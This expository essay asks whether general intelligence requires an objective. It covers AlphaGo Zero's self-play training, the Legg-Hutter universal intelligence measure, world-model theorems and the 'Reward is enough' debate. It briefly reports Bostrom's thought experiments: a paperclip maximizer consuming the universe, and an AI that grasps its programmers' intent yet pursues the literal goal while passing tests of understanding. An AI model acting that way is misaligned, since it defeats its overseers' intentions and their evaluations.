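# Does general intelligence need an objective to optimise, and how would progress in understanding be measured?

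## What does Go give a learner that the wider world does not?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system that could handle the full range of intellectual work people do, rather than one task its builders had in mind. Most work towards it relies on machine learning, in which engineers choose a quantity, let a computer adjust millions or billions of internal numbers to raise or lower it, and then test the result. People in the field loosely call this quantity the objective.

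A program learning the board game Go has a clear objective, winning games, and a rating that measures its strength. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence has anything comparable. Some argue that the methods that mastered Go can't simply be extended to understanding the world, because understanding is not a contest with a result. Others think a broad enough quantity could serve as the objective, such as reward collected over a long life or accuracy in predicting text. "Understanding" here means the testable ability to predict consequences, handle new cases, and use knowledge for purposes other than the one that prompted the learning.

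Go is a good place to start because learning from an objective worked very well there. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built a series of Go programs called AlphaGo. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, became much stronger without studying any human games.

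### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero used reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more total reward. In Go, the reward comes only when the game ends, and is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The learner needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A value function, which estimates the reward to expect from a situation, also helps because it lets the learner judge an unfinished game.

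In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues use a single neural network for both the policy and the value estimate. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters (written θ). This network takes in the current stones and the last few board positions. It outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, and a number v between −1 and +1. The list p is a first guess at a good policy, and v is the value estimate. A v of 0.2 means the player to move is a slight favourite.

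By itself the network picks a move in one pass, with no lookahead. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search adds the lookahead by growing a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree it keeps the network's probability P for that move, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has found beyond that move. A single simulation goes like this:

1. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the largest Q + U, where U = k · P · √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N) and k is a constant. U is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has seldom tried.
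2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the search runs the network once to get p and v for it.
3. The search carries v back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each average Q.

For example, suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. A favoured move with P = 0.4 and 60 visits has a bonus of about 0.07, while an untried move with P = 0.1 has a bonus of 1.0. The search therefore looks at the untried move next, unless the favoured move's average value is above 0.93.

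AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds. It turned the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π, and drew its move from that list. Because the search looked ahead and the network did not, π usually favoured stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, p. The network could learn from this difference without a teacher.

The games come from self-play, in which the opponent is a copy of the program. For every position in a finished game the program records the search's probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then lowers a loss function, a formula that turns a system's errors into one number to make small:

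l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts of the winner. If the player won, the penalty would be 0.8² = 0.64 for a forecast of v = 0.2, but only 0.01 for v = 0.9. The term −π·log p penalises differences between the network's move probabilities, p, and those produced by the search, π. For example, in a position with just three sensible moves, if the search gave π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the network gave p = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the term would be about 1.14. It falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when p equals π, so lowering it moves the network's quick estimate towards the result of the longer search. The last term puts a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. In this term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and c is 0.0001.

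Gradient descent lowers the loss. For every parameter, it calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step that way and repeats with new positions. In a three-day run, Silver and colleagues took 700,000 such steps with 2,048 positions each, drawn from 4.9 million games. The improved network guides the search better, the search then produces better values of π, and the cycle repeats. Apart from the design of the network and the search, the only outside inputs are the rules of Go and the score at the end of each game.

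### What the rating shows

The loss is a poor guide to how well this is going. Its targets move, because a stronger program meets stronger opposition and its network has to match a stronger search. For measuring strength the researchers used Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

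expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 200 points. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Equal ratings give 0.5 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. (The formula as printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper has e where the usual one has 10, which would make a 200-point lead worth only 0.62. The paper's own gloss, a 75% chance of winning for 200 points, fits the usual version.)

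Silver and colleagues ran a tournament among DeepMind's programs with five seconds per move, including a player that used AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

| Program | What it had done or how it learned | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | Self-play; no search during play | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 3,739 |
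| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017; started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play alone, 40 days | 5,185 |

The ratings predict match results well. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master implies an expected score of about 0.87, and it won 89 of 100 games against Master in a separate match with two hours per player. An earlier version had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training. The table also shows that removing the lookahead search lowers AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,100 points.

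Even so, an Elo rating carries less information than a measurement of length. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings also depend on who has played whom. The researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings based on AlphaGo's games against itself were unrealistically high.

### The same recipe in other games

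Perhaps Go suited the network. Its rules are the same at every point on the board, concern neighbouring points, and do not change when the board is rotated or reflected, all of which matches the way image-processing networks work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence against this explanation. Its program, AlphaZero, used almost the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), although the rules of chess and shogi fit such networks less well. Pawns move only forward in both games, and in chess a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The loss kept the same form, except that z could now be 0, for a draw.

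In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

That shows the training method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero from random parameters for each game, so the shogi network could use nothing the chess network had learned. In all three games, one side's gain is also the other's loss and both players see the whole position. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes its method as most directly applicable to games of this kind. Looking beyond games, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, named protein folding, saving energy and the search for new materials as "structured problems". Much of the argument about general intelligence concerns which problems count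 as structured.

### Four contrasts with the wider world

A short program can score any final position in Go under the Tromp-Taylor rules and determine the winner. DeepMind used these rules in training because the scoring conventions people use give no well-defined score when a game ends before the players have settled their borders. Nobody has a similar procedure for determining whether someone understands why a bridge collapsed or why two neighbours fell out. One can check particular answers, and a machine can do much of the checking in mathematics and programming. But correct answers are only evidence of understanding, since a learner may produce them for other reasons.

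Go also lets a learner repeat games quickly and with little computation per game, although AlphaZero needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate all its games. The three-day run got through about 19 complete games per second, in addition to the 1,600 simulations behind every move. DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, explained what makes this possible in an interview for VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis*, at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2018. He said board games are quite easy in some ways because "the transition model between states is ...". A transition model specifies which situation follows from which action. In Go the rules are the transition model, and DeepMind supplied them in full. Hassabis added that real three-dimensional surroundings are much trickier to work out, though a planner needs to do so. To try out 1,600 versions of a conversation before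 speaking, a learner would need a model of the other person, and that model is a large part of the understanding it was supposed to acquire.

Go also gives a learner a single scale of ability. Elo ratings work because any two Go players can play each other and produce a result, and because one number per player predicts those results fairly well. General ability has no obvious counterpart. Hassabis later described AGI to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Researchers can list those capabilities and test each one. But if one system is better at law and another is better at finding its way around a kitchen, someone has to decide how much each ability counts to say which is more intelligent, because their performance doesn't determine that.

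Finally, almost every stone in Go can affect who wins, so a learner that optimises only the result, z, still has reason to attend to the whole board. In the wider world, any one result seems to involve only a small part of what there is to know. Without being taught them, AlphaGo Zero learned openings, the life and death of groups of stones, endgames, ko (a repeating capture), and corner sequences that professionals had not known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, the long capturing sequences that beginners learn early. A narrow objective can therefore teach many concepts, provided that they help to achieve it.

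### The paperclip factory and the dog

That last contrast is central to *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a post by the user meanderingmoose on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post describes GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as the closest approach yet to general intelligence, so it dates from that year or soon after. The title refers to a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a paperclip factory gives an AI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible and the AI turns the whole universe into paperclips. Bostrom concludes that people must choose the final goal with great care. The post raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone could give a generally intelligent system a final goal at all.

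It describes two ways in which such a system might come about. One is to scale up the approach behind AlphaGo, with the natural world in place of the board and paperclips in place of wins. Such a system learns only through changes that bring it closer to its one goal. The other is to build a system with no task-level goal. Each adjustment improves the system's model of the world, which it then uses for whatever problem comes along. The post's example from nature is a small child, who by about age two has a fairly robust grasp of objects, concepts and language, though no single task drove the learning. Its example from engineering is GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of a text and could then write stories, compose poems and attempt sums.

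meanderingmoose pictures training as a landscape to show why the goal-driven design would stall. Every possible setting of the system's parameters is a point, and the lower the point, the better the system does at its goal. Nobody can see the whole landscape, but from any point one can play some games and find out which way is down. Go's landscape has a fairly direct way down, and playing well depends on nearly every stone and every possible move. The post claims that the paperclip landscape is jagged, because there are so many unrelated ways to get more paperclips, and that most of what the system perceives is only indirectly connected with paperclips. Dogs, for instance, have little to do with paperclips, so the system would never form the concept "dog".

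The post is labelled "low confidence", and parts of it warrant that label. Its claim about dogs is best read as a claim about training. An ideal paperclip maker would surely know about dogs, since they are part of the world it acts in and belong to people who might want to stop it, but feedback about paperclips might never teach a real learner that much. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a similar worry in the VentureBeat interview. He called reward signals "wimpy" because a single number that arrives now and then carries little information, yet is used to train a system with millions or trillions of parameters.

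AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search as well as from its reward, so its success does not refute Hinton's point about wimpy rewards. The reward was a single win or loss per game, but for each position the search also gave the network a probability for every possible move, hundreds of numbers where the reward supplies one. The search could do this only because it had exact rules for simulating the consequences of a move. Without fast, accurate simulation, a learner would therefore lose this richer training signal too, which makes the case against simply scaling up AlphaGo stronger than the post's own version of it.

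The post's main distinction is weaker, because GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero both had a quantity to optimise. The post associates gradient descent with the goal-driven design and says that the world-modelling design would do without it. But GPT-3, its leading example of world-modelling, learned by gradient descent on a loss function that measures errors in predicting text. AlphaGo Zero's loss also consists mostly of prediction errors, about who will win and what the search will recommend. Its predictions all concern winning a single game, whereas GPT-3's concern anything that people write about. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that a narrow objective is a poor way to learn about the wider world, but no reason to think that general intelligence works without optimising anything.

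### Three senses of "objective"

"Objective" can mean three things. The training objective is the quantity a learning procedure raises or lowers when it adjusts a system. An evaluation measure is the score people use to judge the finished system. The system's own goal is an outcome the trained system steers towards when it acts.

For AlphaGo Zero, these are the loss l, the Elo rating, and winning the game at hand. They are easy to confuse because all three depend on who won. They also affected one another during training. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55% of those games, it replaced that network in generating training games, so the test results helped determine what later networks learned from.

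Even in Go, the measure used to evaluate a learner can differ from the objective it was trained on. Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one by self-play for three days and the other to imitate human experts. On positions from a collection of professional games, the imitator predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program was much stronger and had overtaken the imitator within the first 24 hours of training. Evaluating the two by their agreement with professionals would have ranked the weaker player first.

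The system's own goal can also differ from what people intended. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI whose final goal is to make people happy. It may understand that its programmers meant something other than what they wrote in the code, and still pursue the goal as written. Such a system could score perfectly on a test of whether it understands human wishes. *Varieties of Doom*, a later LessWrong post, quotes the *Superintelligence* passage while disputing Bostrom's view of when AIs will grasp what people mean.

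The four contrasts between Go and the wider world concern different senses of "objective". How little computation simulation takes and how much of the board affects the result both concern the training objective, because they affect whether there is enough feedback and whether it carries information about most of the environment. The lack of a single scale outside Go concerns evaluation. The ability to check results matters for both training and evaluation, because a program that can determine the winner can supply rewards during training and scores afterwards. None of the contrasts concerns what the finished system will pursue.

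Confusing the senses of "objective" leads to hasty conclusions. Training can have something to optimise even though nobody has an Elo rating for understanding. GPT-3's loss, for example, was well defined, whatever one thinks of the result. The post also concludes too much when it says that designers can clearly give a goal-driven system its final goal by training on it. That inference is safe for AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind wrote a search that explicitly looks for positions with a high estimated chance of winning. A system without such a search has only the tendencies that training produced, and someone would have to find out whether these amount to pursuing the training objective, some other goal, or no particular goal.

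## Can general intelligence be defined as success across many goals?

The most formal answer to the argument from Go is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind. It measures general intelligence as a weighted average of an agent's success at every goal that a computer could score, so it doesn't need a single outcome equivalent to winning at Go.

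### A score over every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. An environment is anything that receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. The environment also supplies the goal, because it determines which actions earn reward. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

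The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

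Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The weighting therefore gives higher scores to agents that would bet on 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but argues against using Occam's razor to justify the formula.

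IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does badly on this measure because it collected a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment but would collect little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and then mostly repeats whatever brought the most reward. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo Zero's finished network would rank low, whatever its Elo rating. The crude learner is limited too, because it considers only the next reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one on the way down. The crude learner stays at the bottom. An agent that looks two rewards ahead climbs, and so scores higher.

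This definition needs objectives to evaluate intelligence. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having any goal, but they argue that nobody could observe that intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. Similarly, they think understanding matters only so far as it changes performance in some well-defined environment.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a candidate for the one it is in, and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it shifts weight towards the candidates that made that observation likely. It then calculates the expected future reward of each available action across all the weighted candidates, allowing for how it would respond to later observations, and takes the action with the highest value.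 No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general procedure can determine which of those will ever finish running.

### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very short program. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a chosen reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Take a miniature version of the measure with just three environments:

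| Environment | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 6 | 1/64 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 6 | 1/64 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0.0016, or about 0.24, and agent B scores about 0.20. Machine 2 reverses the program lengths, so although both agents behave exactly as before, A scores about 0.05 and B about 0.29.

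Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator program first, so by a well-known theorem, switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for judging whether a long string is simple or complex, but it matters much more here because K is an exponent. Four bits change a weight by a factor of 16, as in the table, and a hundred bits would change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

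*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of prior can matter. One of its constructions is a "dogmatic" prior, a set of starting weights that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, such as doing nothing. The prior gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but yields zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment and the normal one produce the same observations, so the agent never learns that departing from the policy would not be punished.

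If reward values run from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number such as 0.01, the construction gives an AIXI that has followed the policy so far a belief of 1/(1 + ε), about 99%, in the punishing environment. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099, because only the environments in the remaining 1% of its belief offer any reward after a departure. So if the policy is to do nothing and AIXI expects more than 0.01 from following it, AIXI does nothing. In a task of predicting a binary sequence, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

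An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the intelligence measure when the measure uses another machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior under which all policies are equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from acting.

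Leike and Hutter deliberately chose machines that cause problems, and they call them unnatural. Their results don't show that switching between two everyday programming languages would change whether a person scores as more intelligent than a chess program. But excluding the bad machines requires a definition of a natural one, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Requiring short translators isn't enough, because with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine. Any limit on translator length also assumes some other machine as the standard. An agent can partly escape a bad prior by exploring more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one such method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent in effect acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. This changes what the agent does, but its score still depends on the reference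 machine.

### From a definition to a test

Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results. Because K cannot be computed, they proposed a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. A short but slow program would then no longer count as simple. Four years later, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still described building a practical test from the definition as "not straightforward".

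In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed sampling the environments from games written in a special description language, and accounting for the finite time an agent has to learn each game. Such environments are more likely to resemble problems people recognise, which random programs mostly don't. Using games also makes the arbitrary choice easier to see, because whoever designs the language decides which games are easy to describe and so appear often in the sample.

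Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, objects to using program length at all. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) traces the problem to treating an agent as software, whose behaviour depends on the machine that interprets it. He recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence instead of the shortest. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) measures the weakness of a statement by the size of its extension, roughly the number of more detailed statements that include it. "It is an animal" is weaker than "it is a black dog" because it leaves more open. A learner that prefers weak hypotheses commits to no more than the evidence requires. But the size of an extension depends on what the vocabulary can express. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* uses the agent's own vocabulary, so it isn't obvious how to compare two very different agents on a common scale.

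### No free lunch

One objection is that no agent could be good at everything, so there is no general intelligence to measure. This objection draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, every search method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

The same thing happens in prediction. Suppose a learner sees two binary digits and has to guess the third, and all eight three-digit sequences are equally likely. Repeating the last digit is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111, which is half of the sequences, and choosing the opposite is right for the other half. No rule can beat 50%, because each opening pair is followed equally often by 0 and by 1. But if 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.2 and the other six sequences have 0.1 each, repeating the last digit succeeds 60% of the time and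 choosing the opposite only 40%.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. That is correct, but it means general ability is possible only because the weights are unequal. An agent can do well overall only relative to an assumption about which environments it will meet, and the choice of reference machine sets one such assumption. It needn't match the assumption built into people. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

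Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and the Mila institute, used the theorem to argue against the idea of AGI on the podcast *The Inside View*. He said that mathematics rules out AGI if the term means a system good at literally anything. He granted that the proof covers all possible tasks, including many that nobody cares about, and that humans show how much generality is possible. He claimed no proof for the tasks people do care about, but he still expected that no single system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat with someone about their grandmother's latest visit.

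In *Response to Blake Richards*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers that the "general" in AGI means "not specific" rather than "universal". He also thinks Richards has the wrong kind of system in mind, one trained network that performs every task directly. Byrnes pictures something more like a very able person who, when asked to fold proteins, downloads a program for it or reads the literature and invents one. He imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann a computing cluster, the relevant literature and 30 years, and asking him to build a protein-folding system, then a robot traffic guard, then a factory. Folding proteins and directing traffic share almost no expertise, but working out what kind of system would do each job, and then building it, takes many of the same skills. Richards had remarked that society already covers many tasks by calling on specialists, and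 wondered whether that would count as AGI. Byrnes says it would, if an AI could call on those specialists or create them.

The theorem doesn't settle the disagreement between Richards and Byrnes, since Richards doesn't claim that it covers the tasks people care about. The remaining question is whether skill at learning and building carries over from one field to another in the real world. Byrnes has one strong piece of evidence that it does, which is that people carry such skill between fields. His von Neumann cases are thought experiments, and he says only "maybe" about them. His reply also makes ability depend on how long a test lasts, so an agent that needs a month to build the right tool would fail a ten-minute exam on every one of Richards's tasks.

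### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Defining general intelligence as success at many goals leaves open whether that success requires understanding, meaning the ability to predict consequences. A large stock of well-chosen reactions might be enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent competent at enough goals must have the information needed to predict what its actions will do. Their theorem concerns many goals in one fixed environment, whereas Legg and Hutter vary the environment.

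The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. There are at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is a series of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between series, such as repairing a machine or else finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series. The agent chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far.

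Competence means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this one must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem states that for n greater than 1 the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of each P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

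For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. Raising n to 5,001 lowers this limit to about 0.011. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail to achieve most of what is achievable, must know P to within about 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001. So even a poor performer needs accurate knowledge to handle long goals. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the event can happen at all.

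The proof recovers P by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. They ask the agent to take a in s ten times, returning to s each time, with the goal that s′ follows either at most r times or more than r times. The agent can't influence the individual outcomes, so a competent one pursues the more likely alternative, and its actions reveal which one that is. If P is 0.3, s′ follows more than twice with probability 0.62, but more than three times with probability only 0.35. An ideal agent therefore switches alternatives between r = 2 and r = 3, and the questioner can infer from this that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. More trials narrow the range, and an imperfect agent widens it because it may switch a little early or late.

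The agent never states a probability, and it may not contain anything that resembles a simulator. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, an internal model that predicts what actions will lead to, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The result holds for any training method, so it gives developers no particular reason to build in a separate world model. The paper nevertheless reads it as support for doing so, on the grounds that agents can't avoid learning a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) likewise cites the theorem as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and trains a language model to simulate the environments in which such agents work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing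 a model implicitly.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but a real environment such as a kitchen has far more than 20 states.

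The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. They need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and the paper also proves that nobody can recover the probabilities from their choices. The theorem does not cover specialists either, because having a broad range of goals is what forces an agent to learn about its wider environment. A paperclip maker that is competent only at goals about paperclips need not know anything about dogs, which fits meanderingmoose's worry about narrow goals.

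The original proof also requires that nothing be hidden from the agent, which is rarely true outside board games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to cases where the agent sees only part of the situation. The proof also doesn't show that an agent understands cause and effect. If a barometer reading and the air pressure always change together, an agent can pursue every goal in that environment without knowing which one drives the other. It needs to know if someone tampers with the barometer. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, so handling new environments takes more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one.

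## Is maximising a reward enough, and must an intelligent system have a goal?

Richens and colleagues tied an agent's knowledge to the range of goals it can handle. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all specialise in reinforcement learning, argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a single goal would be sufficient in a rich enough environment. They propose that perception, language, knowledge and the other abilities associated with intelligence exist because they help an agent collect reward.

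### The squirrel and the pebble collector

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and bluff about its stores so that other animals don't steal them. An engineer might set a separate objective for each ability, such as labelling pictures correctly or recalling a list. The researchers think these separate objectives are unnecessary, because a squirrel that lacks any of the abilities will go hungrier. The single reward also determines how the abilities fit together, which is a hard problem for anyone who builds them separately.

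"Reward is enough" makes two claims. The first is that an agent needs many abilities to earn a high reward in a complex environment. The second, which the paper presents as a conjecture, is that a learner could acquire those abilities by trial and error. The squirrel is better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because evolution had shaped its brain before it began to learn. Silver and colleagues treat evolution as reward maximisation too, with reproductive success as the reward, but evolution took a very long time and a great many animals.

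They also claim that the choice of reward hardly matters. Suppose an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually learn economics and found a pebble-collecting corporation. Meanderingmoose uses almost the same thought experiment, a paperclip factory, to argue the opposite, that the paperclip maker would never form the concept "dog".

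Both verdicts can be right, because an ability can be very valuable to an expert and still bring no reward while it is being learned. Silver and colleagues describe an excellent pebble collector, while meanderingmoose worries about a beginner. A beginner gets a steady reward for walking a little faster and looking a little harder. Its first clumsy attempt to persuade somebody to help would probably earn nothing, and it would need many more attempts before the skill brought any reward.

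The rest of the paper applies the argument to one ability after another. In perception, how dangerous it is to mistake a crocodile for a log depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming, and a fixed score for labelling pictures ignores this. In language, the authors grant that predicting large collections of text had already achieved a lot, but note that people speak to get things done and that no collection covers every situation a speaker will face. For general intelligence, they replace Legg and Hutter's sum over many environments with one long life in a single varied environment. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, and may also meet a drought, an injury or an invasive species, so it has to generalise even though it only ever has one task.

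The evidence comes mostly from games. Besides AlphaZero, the paper cites reinforcement learners that learned object recognition and navigation from Atari scores, and a robot arm rewarded for successful grips that learned to separate objects and to grasp again after a miss. Silver and colleagues admit that these settings are far narrower than those animals face. As in Go, the learners developed abilities that the reward didn't specify, but that doesn't show that a learner would cope in a world where most useful abilities are rewarded late.

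### Is the hypothesis empty?

Any behaviour maximises some possible reward. For example, a stone maximises a reward for lying still. If the hypothesis is only that intelligence maximises reward in this sense, it is compatible with any behaviour.

Silver and colleagues accept that a designer could reward an agent for every correctly identified object or every grammatical sentence, and that its success would teach us little. They say they are making a much stronger claim, that such abilities arise without being specified in the reward and that many different rewards lead to similar abilities. This claim would be weakened if capable agents turned out to need a separate objective for vision, or if a reward for collecting pebbles and a reward for survival produced agents with nothing in common.

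The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence is still hard to test. When an agent fails to learn language, a defender can always reply that the environment wasn't rich enough or the learner wasn't good enough, and the paper defines a good agent as one that succeeds at collecting reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The conjecture about trial-and-error learning is therefore the part worth arguing about, since it concerns what real learners will do. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation has been shown to work only in a limited class of applications and doesn't help as a framework for studying intelligence. The first conclusion fairly describes the evidence from games, but the second is less convincing because the framework explains well why AlphaZero learned what it did.

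### Several rewards at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Peter Vamplew and co-authors object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. They first show that Silver and colleagues do make this assumption, then argue that both animals and artificial agents are better described as pursuing several rewards at once.

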